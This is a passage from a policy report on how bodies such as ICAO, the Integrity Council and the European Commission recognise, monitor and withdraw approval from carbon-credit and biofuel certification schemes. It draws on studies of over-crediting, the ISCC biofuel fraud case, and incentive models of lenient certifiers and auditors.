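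The Board rejected the method but did not examine the Malawi project, so none of this is a judgement on the project itself. But an airline that bought the project's credits because ICAO recognises Gold Standard would not have learned that another assessor had found the method inadequate.

### What studies of results can show

The broadest evidence comes from *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024), which reviews studies that compared projects with credible evidence of what would have happened without them, such as similar forests that had no project. Fourteen of the studies covered 2,346 crediting projects, which had received credits for almost a billion tonnes, about a fifth of all credits issued up to then. Another 51 studies examined similar activities that earned no credits.

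They estimated that less than 16% of those credits represented real reductions. The results varied enormously by type:

| Type of project | Share of credits that represented real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destruction of HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destruction of SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No statistically significant reduction |
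| Improved forest management | No statistically significant reduction |

The spread is a strong reason to check the methods inside schemes, since a single programme may issue credits of several of these types. The stove figure matches that of Gill-Wiehl and colleagues, but two researchers worked on both papers, so it should not count as an independent finding.

The 16% covers only the types of project that researchers had examined rigorously, which account for a fifth of issued credits, though it is often quoted as if it described the whole carbon market. It also describes projects approved under older rules. The Integrity Council has since refused the older renewable methods, and it approved the older US forest method only for credits that represent carbon removed from the air or whose baseline had been re-checked against later data. The study therefore doesn't show what share of today's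 labelled credits is real. It does show that official approval, expert review and paid audits together failed to prevent over-crediting on a huge scale, so a newer approval that relies on the same safeguards deserves some suspicion until it has been tested.

HFC-23 projects did best in the study, yet the Integrity Council put them among the categories very unlikely to pass. That grouping is provisional and not a finding. A project type that delivered real reductions years ago can also fail now, for instance because governments have started to require the same action by law.

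In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) got around the missing baseline by comparing 1,350 wind farms in India, some with CDM credits and some without. They looked for credited farms that were clearly better investments than farms built without credits. If the worse farm was worth building without credits, the better one very probably was too. On this test, at least 52% of the approved credits went to projects that would very likely have gone ahead anyway. The figure is a minimum because the test catches only the clear cases. The result directly supports the 2024 refusal, since the CDM's additionality rules were the ones that failed. It doesn't show whether Verra's stricter financial test works, though researchers could repeat the study once enough wind farms have used that test.

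In *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025) review 25 years of research and argue that over-crediting persists because of problems built into crediting itself, which repeated reforms have not fixed. If they are right, approving better methods will help less than the Integrity Council hopes. The review adds no new measurements, and most of the research it draws on concerns credits that predate the current rules. But the past reforms it describes delivered less than they promised, which is relevant to any new reform.

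Ratings agencies offer figures on newer projects, and they score projects individually, which neither ICAO nor the Integrity Council does. But they sell those scores, and they gain customers when buyers believe that quality varies widely and that official labels miss bad projects. This doesn't make the ratings wrong, and the Integrity Council's working groups are right to read them. The ratings are useful for deciding what to investigate, but they are weak evidence of how well a recognising body is doing its job.

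No study has examined results under the approved methods. Most of those methods are too new to have produced many credits, so for now the argument for the second tick is that it excludes types of credit that did badly in the past.

### The cost of looking deeper

In May 2024 the Integrity Council expected to have largely finished assessing its categories by the end of that September, but more than two years later it was still taking decisions. Some of the delay arises because new methods and versions keep arriving. This extra work comes with approving particular versions, because the body has to assess a method again whenever a programme revises it.

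The Board now has to settle very detailed questions. In July 2026 it discussed three methods for removing and storing carbon, from Isometric, Puro.earth and Verra, and could not agree. The main difficulty was how to count emissions from the energy that a project buys. Suppose a plant stores 100 tonnes and uses grid electricity that caused 30 tonnes of emissions. If the plant may treat its electricity as clean because it has bought renewable power by contract, it earns 100 credits. If not, it earns 70. The Board sent the matter back to its committee until September. At the same meeting it adopted a formal system of interpretations, technical notices and clarifications for its own rules. ICVCM's *Assessment Framework* describes this system as a way to keep assessments consistent as science and markets change.

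When the Integrity Council decides how to count electricity, it is close to writing methods itself. Its conditions on ACR's forest method specify when a project must deduct for leakage and refer to a numbered equation for calculating removals. The Council does not run a central scheme, since it does not register projects or issue credits, and a programme can ignore its conditions if it is willing to sell credits without the label. But the Council now does much of the technical work that recognition was meant to leave to the schemes.

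If every programme revises its stove method to satisfy the same Board, they will all share the Board's mistakes. The Board also becomes responsible for the methods it approves. If one turns out badly, the Board cannot credibly say that it checked only the programme's procedures.

A recognising body can limit its work by checking some methods more closely than others. The Integrity Council used market share and trends to decide the order in which it took the categories in its working groups. This makes sense because an error in a method with 50 million credits does more harm than one in a method with 50,000. A body with few experts could review in depth only the methods that issue the most credits or depend most on things nobody can observe, and rely on the scheme's own review for the rest. Landfill gas methods are suited to lighter review because a meter can measure how much methane a project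 burns, though their additionality still needs a check. Stove and forest methods need closer review because they depend so much on a baseline.

ICAO could improve its checks most easily by using the Integrity Council's existing assessments. If the Council has rejected a programme's method, ICAO could ask the programme to explain why its credits should count for airlines. ICAO would still make the decision, and the burden of proof would fall on the programme. However, the two bodies' judgments would become less independent, and the supply of credits, which already falls far short of what airlines need, would shrink.

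## Monitoring recognised schemes and withdrawing recognition

Approval is based on a scheme's documents from a particular date, but the scheme then keeps revising its methods, changing its registry and adapting to new laws in the countries where it has projects. According to ICAO's web page for 2026, nine of the ten programmes that could supply airlines for 2024 to 2026 reported at least one potentially material change in 2026.

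### ICAO's tasks after approval

To get onto ICAO's list, a programme promises in writing to keep meeting the criteria in the way it described in its application. ICAO's procedures provide several ways to check that it does.

When a programme makes a material change, it must notify ICAO and explain what changed and which answers on its application form are now different. ICAO's Technical Advisory Body (TAB) either confirms that the change clearly fits the criteria or opens a deeper review, with a timetable and a public comment period. If a programme invalidates a whole class of its own credits, airlines can no longer use them, and ICAO marks them in a footnote until the Council confirms the change.

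Every three years TAB re-assesses the programmes that want to stay on the list. It carried out the re-assessment for the period starting in 2027 in 2025, which left time to correct faults. Programmes that are already fully eligible get a shorter re-assessment covering a sample of the criteria. This saves work, but a fault in a criterion outside the sample can persist into another period.

Between re-assessments, anyone can report a suspected breach through an online form. ICAO's staff collect the reports and pass them to TAB before its meetings. TAB may then question the programme, re-assess it earlier than planned or open an investigation. The procedures do not require ICAO to publish these reports or reply to them.

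An investigation follows one of two courses, depending on how serious the breach is.

| | Less severe deviation | Severe offence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | A misunderstanding, or a method that TAB approved but that works badly in practice | False information, a deliberate and unreported breach, refusal to correct a fault, or closing down without a successor |
| Credits during the review | Airlines can use them | Airlines can use them, but ICAO advises them to wait if the review can finish in time |
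| Chance to correct the fault | Yes, under a plan with deadlines | No, though the programme may apply again later |
| Start of revocation | The next three-year period | The day of the Council's decision |

ICAO has no formal way to suspend a programme. The closest equivalent is its advice that airlines wait before cancelling credits from a programme under investigation for a severe offence.

Revocation for a severe offence can also disqualify credits that an airline has already cancelled, so the airline would have to buy replacements. ICAO limits this risk by setting a cut-off one year before the airlines' deadline. If the Council cannot decide by the cut-off, it can still revoke the approval, but the credits stay usable for the period that was running when the review began. For 2024 to 2026, airlines have until the end of January 2028, so the cut-off is the end of January 2027. The Council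 meets three times a year and took its last decisions on programmes in November 2026. A review that TAB opened in December would be very unlikely to finish in time, so the programme's credits would probably stay usable for 2024 to 2026 even if fraud were proven.

ICAO's examples of severe offences all concern a programme's conduct. If TAB found in 2028 that a stove method it had approved was giving five credits for every tonne saved, but nobody had lied, the programme would get time to correct the method. If it failed to, revocation would start in 2030, and airlines could use the existing credits for the whole 2027–2029 period.

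There is a reasonable case for this leniency. An airline that relied on ICAO's approval did nothing wrong, and airlines would hesitate to buy credits that someone else's honest mistake could make worthless. But under this rule, nobody has to make up for the missing tonnes.

### Two changes that TAB reviewed

In June 2025 Gold Standard notified ICAO of new rules for countries that require projects to issue their credits on a national registry. A project would first issue credits on Gold Standard's registry, then cancel them there and have them reissued on the national one. A developer who wanted to sell to airlines would have to reverse the process.

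According to ICAO's report of January 2026, TAB was worried that Gold Standard could neither monitor nor control the credits in between. It was not worried about national registries that only copy data from a programme's registry. TAB left Gold Standard's approval unchanged and recommended a footnote to ICAO's list requiring every programme to keep its credits continuously on its own designated registry. It also set out conditions that might make transfers acceptable, including permanent serial numbers and a reliable way to reconcile the two registries.

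In April, the Council approved TAB's recommendations on registries (ICAO, *CORSIA Newsletter April 2026*, 2026). The recommendations had an immediate effect in Zimbabwe. *CORSIA update*, an article by Lydka Morris for Abatable (2026), reports that several developers there had already cancelled their Gold Standard credits and moved them to the new national registry, which reissued them with an authorisation for CORSIA. Airlines cannot use those credits until TAB finds the arrangements between the registries good enough.

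The Verified Carbon Standard sent its notice in July 2025, after publishing a method for closing coal-fired power plants early and replacing them with renewable electricity. It also wanted TAB to clarify the status of a method for rice fields. TAB accepted the rice method, which had fallen under an exclusion meant for forest projects. It excluded the coal method for 2024 to 2026, as it already had for the following period. The coal method counted the new renewable electricity towards the credited reductions, so TAB wanted a test of whether the wind or solar plants would have been built anyway. It also wanted a clearer account of whether other power stations would burn more fuel to replace the lost supply.

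Neither decision disqualified activities that were already registered and eligible. Both reviews began with a notice from the programme itself, so they provide little evidence of how well ICAO would detect a change that a programme wanted to hide.

### Biofuels in the European Union

The European Commission has recognised private certification schemes for biofuels since 2011. Under the Renewable Energy Directive, EU countries have targets for renewable energy in transport, and a biofuel counts towards them only if it meets rules on land use and emissions. Auditing firms check producers and traders on behalf of a scheme. Once the Commission has recognised the scheme, an EU country may not ask a supplier for further evidence that its certified fuel meets those rules.

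Fuel made from certain wastes counts double, so 1,000 units of energy from used cooking oil count as 2,000. A trader who passes off fresh palm oil as used oil can therefore sell ordinary fuel at a premium. Once a factory has turned the oil into biodiesel, inspectors depend largely on paperwork to know where the oil came from.

In 2016 the European Court of Auditors concluded in a special report that this system was not fully reliable. The Commission had recognised schemes that lacked adequate procedures for verifying that waste was really waste. In some schemes only a few companies controlled governance, which created a risk of conflicts of interest. The Commission did not supervise schemes after recognising them, so it could not be sure that they applied the standards they had submitted.

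The EU then tightened the rules in stages. In 2018, a new version of the Directive made national authorities responsible for supervising the auditing firms. In 2022, the European Commission issued a regulation to make verification more uniform across schemes, and in 2025 it amended the regulation to define certification bodies as independent, accredited firms.

### The dispute over ISCC

International Sustainability and Carbon Certification (ISCC), a German organisation, runs the most widely used of these schemes. On 28 March 2023 Germany told the Commission that biodiesel from China might carry false ISCC certificates. Producers had allegedly made the fuel from materials that did not qualify for double counting. Germany invoked a clause of the Directive that lets a member state ask the Commission to examine whether particular fuels meet the criteria.

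A committee of member states approved the Commission's draft answer, which Europalov's *Fornybardirektivet 2018 om økt bruk av fornybar energi (RED II)* (2025) reproduces. The Commission could not establish whether the fuel met the rules, but it found "serious irregularities" in how ISCC and its auditing firms had worked.

When ISCC found irregularities, it withdrew the companies' certificates but did not invalidate the proofs of sustainability, the documents that accompany each batch of fuel. A company could therefore lose its right to sell certified fuel while the fuel it had already sold still counted towards the targets.

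The Commission's answer allowed Germany to demand further evidence for Chinese biodiesel imported between April 2022 and December 2024. The Commission conceded that suppliers had probably already sold the fuel, so nobody could check it any more. The Directive gives the Commission six months to decide such cases, but the draft appeared after 26 months.

In March 2025 the same committee also discussed a much stronger measure, suspending recognition of ISCC for waste-based fuels for two and a half years, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission not yet taken decision on suspension of ISCC EU certification*. The Maritime Executive's *EU Scrutinizes Fraud in Certification of Biofuels* explained that a suspension would have let member states choose whether to accept ISCC certificates. It also cited an estimate, based on data from European fuel regulators, that 1.8 million tons of fraudulent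 palm-oil waste had entered the EU with ISCC certificates in 2023.

ISCC told Argus that the plan seemed baseless and that other schemes could not fill the gap. It had an obvious interest in arguing this, but practically all sustainable biofuel for ships was trading with ISCC certification, according to ENGINE's *EU weighs ISCC-EU certification suspension amid biofuel fraud concerns* (2025).

ENGINE's *EU may push ISCC to suspend certifications in high-risk supply chains* (2025) reported that by early April the idea had narrowed, and the EU was expected to press ISCC to suspend certificates only in the riskiest supply chains. A person familiar with the system told ENGINE that ISCC had grown too fast and relied too heavily on subcontracted auditors.

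At the end of that month the Commission gave ISCC's updated rules a positive technical assessment, according to an ISCC announcement in Biobased Diesel Daily's *European Commission gives positive technical assessment for ISCC EU under RED III*. The European Commission (2024) had also widened ISCC's recognition in December 2024, while the German case was still open. These decisions do not conflict with the talk of suspension, because the Commission was answering different questions. A scheme's written rules can be satisfactory, for forest biomass or for everything it covers, while its auditors in China do poor work.

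The Commission closed its examination in mid-2025 without suspending ISCC. It had found systemic weaknesses in the audits but could not confirm fraud, according to EU Reporter's *Commission concludes examination of potential Chinese biofuel imports fraud*. It said it might ask schemes for action plans, and it was discussing when to make all companies use an EU database that traces fuel from its source. It planned to finish revising the 2022 regulation in early 2026.

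That revision is late. A document from the Council of the EU puts the review at the end of 2026, and in August Eurogas (2026), a gas industry association, was still proposing additions to the text. ISCC also faces another assessment, because the Directive limits each recognition to five years and the decision on ISCC took effect in April 2022.

Germany has begun to rely less on certificates. Under a draft bill of January 2026, even certified fuel would not count towards the German quota without confirmation that the competent authority had inspected the production site. The bill would also end double counting. UFOP's *Amendment to GHG Quota Act sets precedent for fraud prevention* (2026) welcomed both changes. UFOP represents German oilseed growers, whose crops compete with waste oil, so its approval is unsurprising. The inspection rule comes close to demanding extra evidence, which member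 states normally may not do under the Directive. If enough countries adopted such rules, EU recognition would lose much of its value even if it were never withdrawn.

### When another body doubts the same scheme

ICAO also recognises ISCC to certify aviation fuels under CORSIA. In January 2026 Mahoney Environmental (2026), an American company that collects used cooking oil, announced that it had ISCC certification for both the EU and CORSIA. Germany's allegations concerned Chinese biodiesel and did not involve Mahoney. But if ISCC supervises its auditors badly, its CORSIA certificates may also be affected.

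The Commission's findings do not bind ICAO, and ICAO should not simply copy them, since a body may object to something that matters only under its own rules. A recognising body does better to ask the scheme to share the other body's findings and explain, by a fixed date, which ones also apply to certificates issued under its own recognition. It can then decide for itself without repeating the whole investigation.

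ICAO's procedures for carbon credits would not reliably trigger such a request. A programme has to report changes to its own rules, but not investigations by other authorities. TAB would learn of the doubt only if a member noticed it or somebody reported it through the online form. A recognising body could close this gap by requiring schemes to report such investigations.

Secrecy makes this harder. The EU committee's discussions on biofuels are confidential, and ISCC complained that the account of the March meeting that became public was misleading, according to Biofuels Digest's *ISCC clarifies EU investigations* (2025). Another recognising body that wanted to act on the Commission's concerns would have had little information beyond press reports.

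According to ICAO (2026), its member states want ICAO's fuel certification to be the accepted basis for international aviation. Producers would then not have to certify the same fuel several times. Fewer bodies would also have a reason to check ISCC's work themselves.

### The EU's carbon removal schemes

The EU is now applying recognition to carbon removals, such as storing carbon dioxide underground, under a regulation adopted in 2024. The Commission writes the methods and private schemes apply them. According to ESG Post's *EU adopts rules to launch bloc-wide carbon removals certification system*, the Commission assesses each scheme against the relevant method and, if it passes, recognises it for five years. Renewable Carbon's *Commission adopts rules and launches initiatives to boost carbon removals and carbon* describes further rules on transparency, audits, and the appointment and supervision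 of auditing firms. The biofuel system had been weak in these areas.

The Commission adopted its first methods, for permanent removals, on 3 February 2026. According to European Accreditation, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU then had at least two months to object, and the Commission could begin recognising schemes only once the methods were in force. The earliest possible recognition was in late April. Methods for carbon farming were still in draft in February. Any recognition under this system is therefore too recent to have been renewed or withdrawn.

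Common methods should make it easier to withdraw recognition, because a developer whose scheme lost recognition could in principle move to another without redesigning the project. But if a common method turned out to be wrong, the Commission would have to correct its own method.

### Why withdrawal is rare

Programmes usually leave ICAO's list when their recognition expires and is not renewed, as happened to the Clean Development Mechanism after the 2021 to 2023 period. The expiry date lets ICAO drop a programme without accusing it of wrongdoing, and credits that were already recognised keep their status.

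Withdrawing recognition partway through a period is much harder, partly because motorists have already burned the certified biodiesel and governments have counted it in their national accounts. Cancelling the certificates would mean reopening those accounts and demanding new fuel from companies that bought certified fuel in good faith. Those companies would have a strong complaint and might sue.

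ICAO would also struggle to find substitutes. Lydka Morris wrote in April 2026 that the largest source of CORSIA credits was Guyana's forest programme under Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART). ART raises the baselines for countries with little past deforestation, such as Guyana, and a month later the Integrity Council found these raised baselines inadequate. If ICAO reached the same view and withdrew Guyana's credits, it would remove CORSIA's largest source of credits during a shortage.

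Withdrawing recognition is also politically difficult. Guyana is one of the governments that ICAO serves, and the European Biodiesel Board, an industry association, told Argus that a suspension of ISCC would have affected thousands of companies. The people who would benefit from a withdrawal are spread out, and most will never hear of it.

The burden of proof also tends to reverse after approval. A new applicant has to convince the recognising body, but the Chinese biodiesel stayed valid despite the Commission's doubts unless Germany decided otherwise. A new applicant whose audits raised that much doubt ought to fail. The recognising body can reduce this difference by stating in advance that recognised schemes must keep proving that they comply, and that unexplained irregularities are enough for a partial suspension.

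### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Certificates already issued | Who bears most of the cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | Usually stay valid | Developers who use the excluded method | A fault in one method or type of project |
| End date | Stay valid until that date | The scheme, which has time to adapt | An honest error in the scheme's rules |
| Replacement | Stay valid, and the scheme cancels good ones to match | The scheme | An error that somebody can count |
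| Suspension of new certificates | Stay valid | Producers waiting for certificates, including honest ones | Suspected bad audits during an investigation |
| Full withdrawal | May become worthless | Buyers, unless the scheme compensates them | Fraud, or refusal to correct a serious fault |

Replacement is the only one of these measures that both repairs the damage and protects the buyer. If a programme labels credits that fall outside its scope and an airline has already cancelled them, ICAO requires the programme to cancel an equal number of eligible credits. At $12.50 a credit, replacing 180,000 credits, as many as Shell retired for Japan Airlines, would cost $2.25 million. The $5 million of liability insurance that ICAO requires would buy 400,000 credits, if the insurer agreed to pay. Replacing 10 million credits would cost $125 million, and there might not be that many eligible credits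 for sale.

ICAO's replacement rule also leaves out credits that are within scope but rest on an inflated baseline. Extending the rule to these credits would give programmes a strong reason to avoid generous methods, but it could also bankrupt a programme over an estimate that experts had accepted at the time. A reserve might be a workable compromise. Each programme would set aside a small share of the credits it issues and use them when a later review lowers the estimate.

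The EU could have suspended new certificates while it examined the German complaint. If the Commission had stopped ISCC from certifying Chinese waste-based biodiesel six months after Germany's letter, fuel already sold would have kept its status, and the amount in doubt would have stopped growing 15 months before the examination period ended. Honest Chinese producers would have lost sales before anyone had proved anything. They could have regained access through extra inspections, and a fixed end date would have put pressure on the Commission to finish. The EU did impose an anti-dumping duty on Chinese biodiesel in 2025, but such duties address unfair prices and also apply to fuel made from genuine waste.

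### Signs that monitoring has become a formality

It is a warning sign if problems come to light only through the scheme's own notices, because outsiders may not know that they can report them, or may have learned that nothing happens when they do. TAB's findings on Gold Standard and the Verified Carbon Standard both began with the schemes' own notices, whereas a member state raised the alarm over Chinese biodiesel. ICAO could publish how many outside reports it receives and what it does with them.

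Renewal can become automatic, but ICAO's four renewals in 2025 do not appear to have been, since TAB changed the exclusions for the Verified Carbon Standard. It would be more worrying if programmes kept the same scope at every renewal, or if TAB repeated its requests for further action in successive reports without setting a deadline.

Slow investigations are a clearer sign of weak monitoring, because a scheme has little to fear from findings that usually come after buyers have used its certificates. Another such sign is that the recognising body habitually answers complaints about bad audits by reading the scheme's revised rulebook, since checking the audits themselves takes visits and samples.

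A recognising body can check every year, without visiting factories, whether a scheme's certified volumes exceed estimates of the available raw material. In May 2025, S&P Global reported that lobby groups had raised the alarm about a mismatch of this kind, with biofuel imports larger than China, Malaysia and Indonesia could plausibly produce.

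## Keeping competition between schemes from lowering quality

A developer whose stove project fails at one recognised scheme can try another, and an airline can use credits from either. Schemes depend on fees from developers, so they have reason to compete for their business. A scheme can compete by charging less, deciding faster or offering a better method, such as measuring fuel use with meters instead of household surveys. It can also compete by being lenient, approving projects that a careful assessor would reject or issuing more credits than a careful assessor would allow.

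Outsiders can't always tell a better method from a lenient one. A shorter household survey may save money without losing accuracy, or it may miss the families who went back to using an open fire. If a recognising body banned every cheap method, it would lose one of the main benefits of having several schemes.

Minimum criteria prevent leniency in a scheme's written rules, but they do much less to prevent it in the judgments its staff make. Suppose that the 1,000 households in the earlier example cut their emissions from 4,000 to 2,000 tonnes a year with new stoves, and that research supports any share of non-renewable wood between 30% and 50%. A scheme that accepts 30% issues 600 credits, and one that accepts 50% issues 1,000. Both can cite research, so both may meet a criterion that requires credible assumptions, but the developer gets two-thirds more credits from the second.

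A minimum can also lead stricter schemes to lower their requirements towards it, because a scheme that asks for more risks losing developers and gains nothing from ICAO in return.

### How applicants choose a certifier

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes a game in three steps. First, the owner of a product or idea picks a certifier, knowing that certifiers differ in how much they favour owners over users. The certifier then studies the offering and decides whether to endorse it, perhaps after demanding changes. Finally, users decide whether to buy. A tough certifier is less likely to approve, but its approval makes users more willing to buy or to pay more.

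In a hypothetical example, a developer has a 50% chance of approval at a tough scheme, whose credits sell for $20, and a 90% chance at a lenient one, whose credits sell for $10. The expected revenue per credit is $10 at the tough scheme and $9 at the lenient one, so the developer chooses the tough scheme. If both schemes then gain recognition and airlines pay $12 for any eligible credit, the expected revenue becomes $6 at the tough scheme and $10.80 at the lenient one. The developer switches to the lenient scheme, even though neither scheme has changed its rules.

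In this model, a certifier benefits from being strict only if users know how strict each certifier is and care about it. An airline that needs credits to meet an obligation has little reason to care, and recognition gives credits from strict and lenient certifiers the same standing.

Lerner and Tirole also conclude that the more attractive an offering is, the friendlier the certifier its owner will choose, because users already think well of the offering and need less persuading. So a developer who picks a lenient scheme isn't necessarily hiding anything, and a lenient scheme may have many sound projects. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, an empirical study of bodies that set technical standards, likewise found that better standards tended to come from bodies that were friendlier to the technology's owners, and that those bodies demanded fewer concessions.

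In Lerner and Tirole's model, regulation cannot improve on private choices when offerings are mildly attractive, and partial regulation does harm when they are attractive. Carbon regulators should be cautious about applying this result, because users in the model buy according to what the offering is worth to them, whereas most of the harm from a bad carbon credit falls on people who never bought it.

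### The comparison with credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds and similar investments by the risk of default, and the company issuing them usually pays for the rating. After many top-rated mortgage products collapsed in 2007 and 2008, economists examined whether competition between agencies had improved or worsened ratings.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a rating agency with imperfect information about an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. The issuer sees the proposed rating and pays only if it wants the agency to publish it. Some investors understand this conflict of interest, while others take ratings at face value. If an investment defaults, investors discover whether the agency lied, and if it did, they ignore its ratings from then on.

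A credit rating agency inflates a rating when the fee exceeds the value of the business it can expect to lose by doing so. Inflating ratings is more profitable when many investors take them at face value and when a default is unlikely to expose the practice, so Bolton and colleagues expect more of it in boom times.

Bolton and colleagues find that two honest rating agencies leave the market worse off than one, even though two should be able to give investors more information. This is because the issuer can shop for a rating, publishing a good one and withholding the rest. If an agency judges correctly 80% of the time, a bad investment has a 20% chance of a good rating. With two agencies that make mistakes independently, the chance of at least one good rating is 36%, and with ten it is 89%.

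This result holds only if enough investors are trusting and a first good rating is worth more than a second. If every investor understood the incentives involved, shopping for ratings would fail. Competition can also be better, since two honest agencies do more good than a single agency that inflates its ratings. The main version of the model treats the value of a reputation as fixed. In a simple two-period version, where that value depends on future profits, a single agency was always better than competition.

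Bolton and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Becker and Milbourn, which found that the quality of corporate bond ratings declined as a third agency, Fitch, became a stronger competitor. That fits the model, though something else could have caused both changes.

ICAO's list for 2024 to 2026 has ten programmes, but the 89% would overstate the danger there, because each application costs money and schemes that borrow the same CDM methods tend to make the same mistakes. But airlines have less reason than trusting investors to keep certifiers honest. An investor who trusts a bad rating loses money and learns from it, whereas an airline with an eligible but worthless credit has still met its obligation. The recognising body therefore has to penalise lenient schemes if buyers don't.

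### How likely withdrawal has to be

Take a scheme that receives 100 applications a year and charges 10 for each approval. If it is strict, it approves 60 and earns 600. If it is lenient, it approves 90 and earns 900, so leniency brings in 300 more a year. If the recognising body catches it and withdraws recognition, the scheme loses three years of the fees it would have earned by being strict, or 1,800. Leniency stops paying when

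*p* × 1,800 > 300, that is, when *p* > 1/6,

where *p* is the yearly chance that the body both detects the leniency and withdraws recognition.

One in six is harder to achieve than it may sound, because *p* is the chance of detecting leniency multiplied by the chance of withdrawing recognition once it is detected. A body that withdraws recognition in one of every four cases it detects would have to detect leniency in more than two years out of three. If it withdraws recognition in only one case out of ten, better monitoring alone cannot deter leniency, because even with certain detection the expected loss is only 180.

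A delay in revoking recognition matters less than an unwillingness to revoke it. Under ICAO's rules for less severe breaches, revocation starts with the next three-year period, so a lenient scheme could keep its extra income for up to three years, a total of 900. To deter this, the chance of losing recognition would have to exceed one half over the whole period, or about 21% a year, compared with 17% without the delay.

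These sums leave out competition for applicants. If leniency also attracts 20 applicants a year from a strict rival, the lenient scheme approves 108 of 120 and earns 1,080. Its gain is now 480, and the chance of withdrawal needed to offset it rises to 27%. The rival's income falls from 600 to 480 although it did nothing wrong, which gives it a reason to relax its own standards.

A smaller penalty can deter more than a large one that the body rarely uses. A scheme might lose 360 if the body excludes one of its methods, a fifth of what it would lose from full withdrawal. If the body excludes the method in nine out of ten cases of leniency it detects, the scheme can expect to lose 324 per detected case, compared with 180 if the body fully withdraws recognition in one out of ten. The expected loss of 324 outweighs the original gain of 300 only if the body detects nearly all leniency.

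### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Verifiers also compete for customers, and researchers have tested a way to make them more honest. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The rules already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, required audit teams to be recertified every two years, and let the regulator decertify firms that filed false reports.

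Even so, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They left about half of the plants, selected at random, under the old system. For the others they made four changes:

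- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They had independent engineers repeat 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. They called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, with 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of the auditors and 40,000 or 35,000 for the rest.

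Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The reforms cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the reformed plants. This makes it unlikely that the reforms simply attracted more honest firms.

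Six months after the last audits, the reformed plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance.

Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where readings were more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they were less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed plants' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

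Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. They argue that the reforms depend on each other. Back-checks alone would do little while plants could still hire lenient auditors, and random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the audit.

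They tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They also warn that the effects might fade over a longer period, for instance if the engineers who did the back-checks began to collude with auditors.

### Whether auditors can rescue carbon offsets

Carbon developers choose and pay their verifiers, much as Gujarat's factories did. Giles and Coglianese (2025) argued in a *Science* editorial, *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, that auditors working under this arrangement cannot guarantee that credits are real. In an earlier, longer report, they examined 95 Verra-registered projects that previous research had found to be seriously over-credited.

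According to figures in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, 21 of the 33 auditors approved by Verra took part in at least one of 305 audits of these projects. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) cites this as evidence of extensive audit failure.

Giles and Coglianese blame the auditors' financial interest in keeping their clients and self-serving bias, a largely unconscious tendency to read evidence in the client's favour, which is strongest where the evidence leaves room for judgment. Accounting Today quotes them as writing that "No quantitative measurement can demonstrate that a project is additional or permanent."

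They don't expect schemes to correct the bias, because Verra's fees depend on the number of credits that projects claim. In their report, as quoted by Drilled, they write that sellers, buyers and registries "all gain when projects claim more credits".

Verra replied that its system was rigorous and that new methods would improve it further. It said the research behind the criticism seemed to have started from its conclusion. The auditors' trade association complained of selective sampling and added that auditors check whether a project follows the rules, while the programme is responsible for issuing credits. Another critic told Accounting Today that much of the market no longer relies on an auditor's yes or no, because it now has ratings of each project's risk.

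Giles and Coglianese deliberately chose bad projects to see whether only a few auditors had approved them, and they said that the projects were not typical, so the complaint about sampling is misplaced. But their count cannot show that developers' money caused the failures, because they had no comparison group of projects whose auditors were assigned and paid by someone other than the developer. With 305 audits spread over a few dozen firms, most of the firms would probably appear in the count even if all of them were impartial.

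The association's point about auditors' duties is harder to dismiss. An auditor who correctly applies a generous stove method will approve too many credits, whoever pays for the audit. Reforms like Gujarat's would catch an auditor who never visited the village, but they would not correct the method's assumed share of non-renewable wood. The same point counts against advertising audits as proof that credits are real, the practice Giles and Coglianese set out to criticise. Ratings can help voluntary buyers, but they don't affect whether a credit is eligible under CORSIA.

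### Whether a label raises prices or standards

If buyers paid enough extra for credits from strict schemes, competition would push quality up. In the example above, the strict scheme would earn 900, the same as the lenient one, if it could charge 15 instead of 10 for each of its 60 approvals.

Evidence on prices is limited. S&P Global reported a premium of $5 to $6 for CORSIA credits likely to satisfy the European Commission when first-phase credits sold for around $10, so an official distinction between better and worse credits can change prices by about half. However, buyers were probably paying for access to European airlines rather than for quality. A premium also goes to the developer first, and the scheme benefits only if it can raise its fees or attract more projects.

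There is better evidence that schemes change their rules to get a label. The most convincing case is Verra's renewable electricity method. The Integrity Council refused such methods in 2024 because of their additionality tests, then approved Verra's after Verra had strengthened its test.

Verra's new way of setting forest baselines and its withdrawal of an older stove method also suggest that the label helped raise quality. However, researchers and journalists were also criticising Verra in these years, so the label may not be the only cause.

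The label's influence is also limited, because Verra can raise its standards in new methods and still earn fees from old ones as long as some buyers don't ask for the label.

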